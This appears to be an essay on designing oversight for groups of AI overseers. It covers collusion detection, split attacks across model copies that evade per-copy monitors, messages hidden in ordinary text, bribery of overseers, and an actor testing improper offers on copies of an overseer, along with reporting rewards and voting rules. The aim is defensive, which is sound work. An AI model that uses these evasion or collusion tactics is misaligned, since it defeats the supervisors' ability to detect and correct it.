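Tests on AI systems show why there should be no private channel alongside the readable one. In the committee experiments by Mohsin and Rahman, colluders planned in private and said little in public. The researchers built the best detector they could using every agent's public statements. Allowing one false alarm per hundred honest discussions, it caught 5 per cent of attempts to collude before the vote. A detector with access to the private messages would have had far more evidence, although agents may learn to hide messages in ordinary text.

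Supervisors should also read the overseers' messages together. Mohsin and Rahman describe work by Makins and colleagues in which several copies of a model each carried out part of an attack. Monitors that examined one copy at a time missed the attack unless they knew which copies belonged together. Colluding overseers could divide a false story among themselves in the same way.

Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages to information the task requires, which leaves less room to hide other messages in them. Overseers could fill in a form with boxes for the case, the evidence and the verdict. But an overseer might discover something the form doesn't cover, such as an attempt by the agent to copy itself. It should then be able to write freely, perhaps on condition that a person reads the message before the other overseers do.

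The hardest part is telling collusion from cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Systems with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and a monitor that punishes all coordination will discourage honest overseers from helping each other. In a new field, people may not know how the overseers would have behaved if they were acting independently.

Whether overseers hid information from their supervisors may be a better sign of failed oversight than whether they coordinated. Five overseers that share evidence and then object in nearly the same words have probably done their job, while five that pass the valves without opening the inspection log have not, even if they never exchanged a message. Checking for hidden information still requires supervisors who want to find it. If the supervisors work for the company they are watching, someone outside the company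 should also get a copy of the overseers' messages.

### Separate deals and rewards for reporting them

A ban on separate terms would require the actor to offer every overseer the same contract, information and explanations, at the same time and on a shared record. Che and Spier propose a similar covenant for plaintiffs, and the allies who defeated Napoleon promised not to make peace separately. For AI overseers, information may matter more than money. The actor could send one overseer the complete maintenance log and another a flattering summary, then tell each that the other is incompetent.

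The timing matters because sellers in Boone and colleagues' experiment gained more from approaching buyers one at a time than from offering them different terms. But equal terms alone are not enough, since Dal Bó's cheap bribe involves making every voter the same offer. The ban would therefore have to cover payments that depend on how others vote, and an actor willing to bribe overseers may be willing to break it too.

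If all five overseers receive the same information, a single misleading document can also fool them all. Supervisors could reduce this risk by giving each overseer some extra records that the actor hasn't selected. Idowu and colleagues recommend different but overlapping information because colluders then find it harder to tell whether a partner has betrayed them. Honest overseers may have the same difficulty until they can compare their records in the shared channel.

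Because the actor can break a ban in secret, overseers need a reason to report improper offers. Competition authorities have long given cartel members such a reason. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems. The first to report a scheme would be immune from penalties and might earn a bounty, and later reports would earn less.

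They describe one version, proposed by Banerjee, that might cost nothing to run. The authority promises to compensate the first pricing program that undercuts a cartel if the other members retaliate. If the promise is believable, every program has an incentive to undercut first, so the cartel collapses and the authority never has to pay. Overseers would need a comparable promise that they won't lose their next assignment for reporting a colleague.

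Designers can also keep the size of the reward secret. In *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017), an inspector who hides evidence may lose a well-paid job. Suppose the company gains 50 points from leaving the valves faulty and loses 100 if the inspector reports them. If all inspectors are paid the same, an inspector who hides the evidence must lose at least 50 points on average. Otherwise, the company could bribe the inspector for less than it gains.

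Now suppose half the inspectors have 50 points to lose and half have nothing, and the company can't tell which are which. A token bribe works half the time, but the company loses 100 the other half, or about 50 on average. A bribe of slightly more than 50 always works, but costs as much as the company gains. Either way, the company no longer profits from the fault, even though inspectors have only half as much at stake on average. Ortner and Chassang report savings of more than 50 per cent in plausible versions of their simplest case.

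Random pay can backfire if inspectors already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes and the company can't observe this. It also fails if inspectors can prove to the company what they are paid, which an AI overseer might do just by repeating its instructions. A safer version might vary how closely the supervisors check each overseer, since the same argument applies to scrutiny. Supervisors would then have to measure success carefully, because a fall in reports could mean that the actor was behaving better or that it had found an easier way to keep overseers quiet.

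Rewards for reporting also encourage false accusations. Two overseers could take turns proposing a scheme and reporting each other. If a report earns 10 points and the accused loses 6, the pair gains 4 points each time. Supervisors can remove this profit by making the penalty larger than the reward, but a false accusation then does more harm to an innocent overseer.

It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system. Supervisors could lower its score in training, take away its tools or remove it from the group. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs stopped learning to collude once high prices carried a large enough penalty. But those programs kept learning throughout the test. If an overseer has finished training and won't remember a penalty, the penalty may have no effect beyond taking the overseer out of service.

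Even that may achieve little if copies of the overseer are still running. A developer could also change a banned model by 1 per cent and release it under a new name with a clean record. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible and reopen every case the model had handled. Investigators may still struggle to work out who was at fault. A bad decision by five overseers could come from one of them, from their training or from their instructions, and Idowu and colleagues offer no reliable way to separate these causes. Some overseers may have nothing to confess, like the agents that drifted into approving work they hadn't checked.

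Rewarding overseers for reporting improper offers also works less well if the actor can copy an overseer. Suppose an improper offer has a one in a hundred chance of persuading an overseer. Without a copy, the actor would expect 99 refusals, and possibly 99 reports, for each success. With a copy, it can test thousands of offers in private and send the real overseer only one that it knows will work, so the real overseer never receives a failed offer to report. Keeping overseers' weights away from the actor may therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

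Idowu and colleagues say that most of the proposals in their mapping still need testing, and they warn that the proposals may interfere with each other. For example, cutting off communication to prevent collusion could leave an overseer with no way to report it.

### Overseers with unequal abilities

The five overseers will probably differ in ability, especially if they come from different developers. The strongest could be given a veto over either the plant or the alarm, with very different effects. A veto over the plant lets it stop the actor by itself and leaves the others free to object. But if it has a veto over the alarm, nothing happens unless it agrees, so the actor needs to win over only that overseer, however many others there are.

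The United Nations Security Council shows how badly the second arrangement can fail when the actor being checked is also a member. In February 2022, 11 of its 15 members supported a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. Two days later the same majority used a procedural vote, which no member can veto, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. The Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 but couldn't force Russia to withdraw.

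If accuracy were the only concern, there would be a strong case for following the most accurate overseer. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time and each of the other four is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and faulty plans are as common as sound ones, each vote should have a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the overseer's accuracy. The most accurate overseer's vote then has a weight of 2.94, and each of the others has 0.85. Three of the others have a combined weight of only 2.54, so all four must disagree with the most accurate overseer to outvote it. An actor that had corrupted that overseer would therefore need only one more vote to get a faulty plan approved.

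A weaker overseer that can't decide a case can still be useful if it can demand a review. The US Supreme Court works somewhat like this, since it normally takes five of the nine justices to decide a case but only four to agree to hear one. For AI overseers, the weighted vote could settle ordinary cases, while a smaller number of objections could send a case to human supervisors. The strongest overseer could not block the review.

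The threshold for a review shouldn't be too low if the weaker overseers make many mistakes. If each of the four independently objects to 30 per cent of sound plans, at least one will object to 76 per cent of them. Requiring two objections lowers the share of sound plans sent for review to 35 per cent, which may still be too many for people to handle. Requiring evidence that a person can check quickly, such as a missing inspection date, would lower it further. A weak overseer may be able to find such evidence even if it can't judge whether the whole plant is safe.

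Weaker overseers may also need more protection than stronger ones if they care least about the outcome and the actor follows Chan's ranking. Supervisors who mostly audit the strongest system could then miss the first attempt at corruption.

If supervisors save time by giving each weaker overseer a fixed number of reviews per month, the actor could use them up by doing several suspicious but harmless things early in the month, then do something harmful once none are left. Supervisors could instead limit an overseer only after reviews had repeatedly found its evidence to be false. The actor then couldn't use up an honest overseer's requests just by acting suspiciously.
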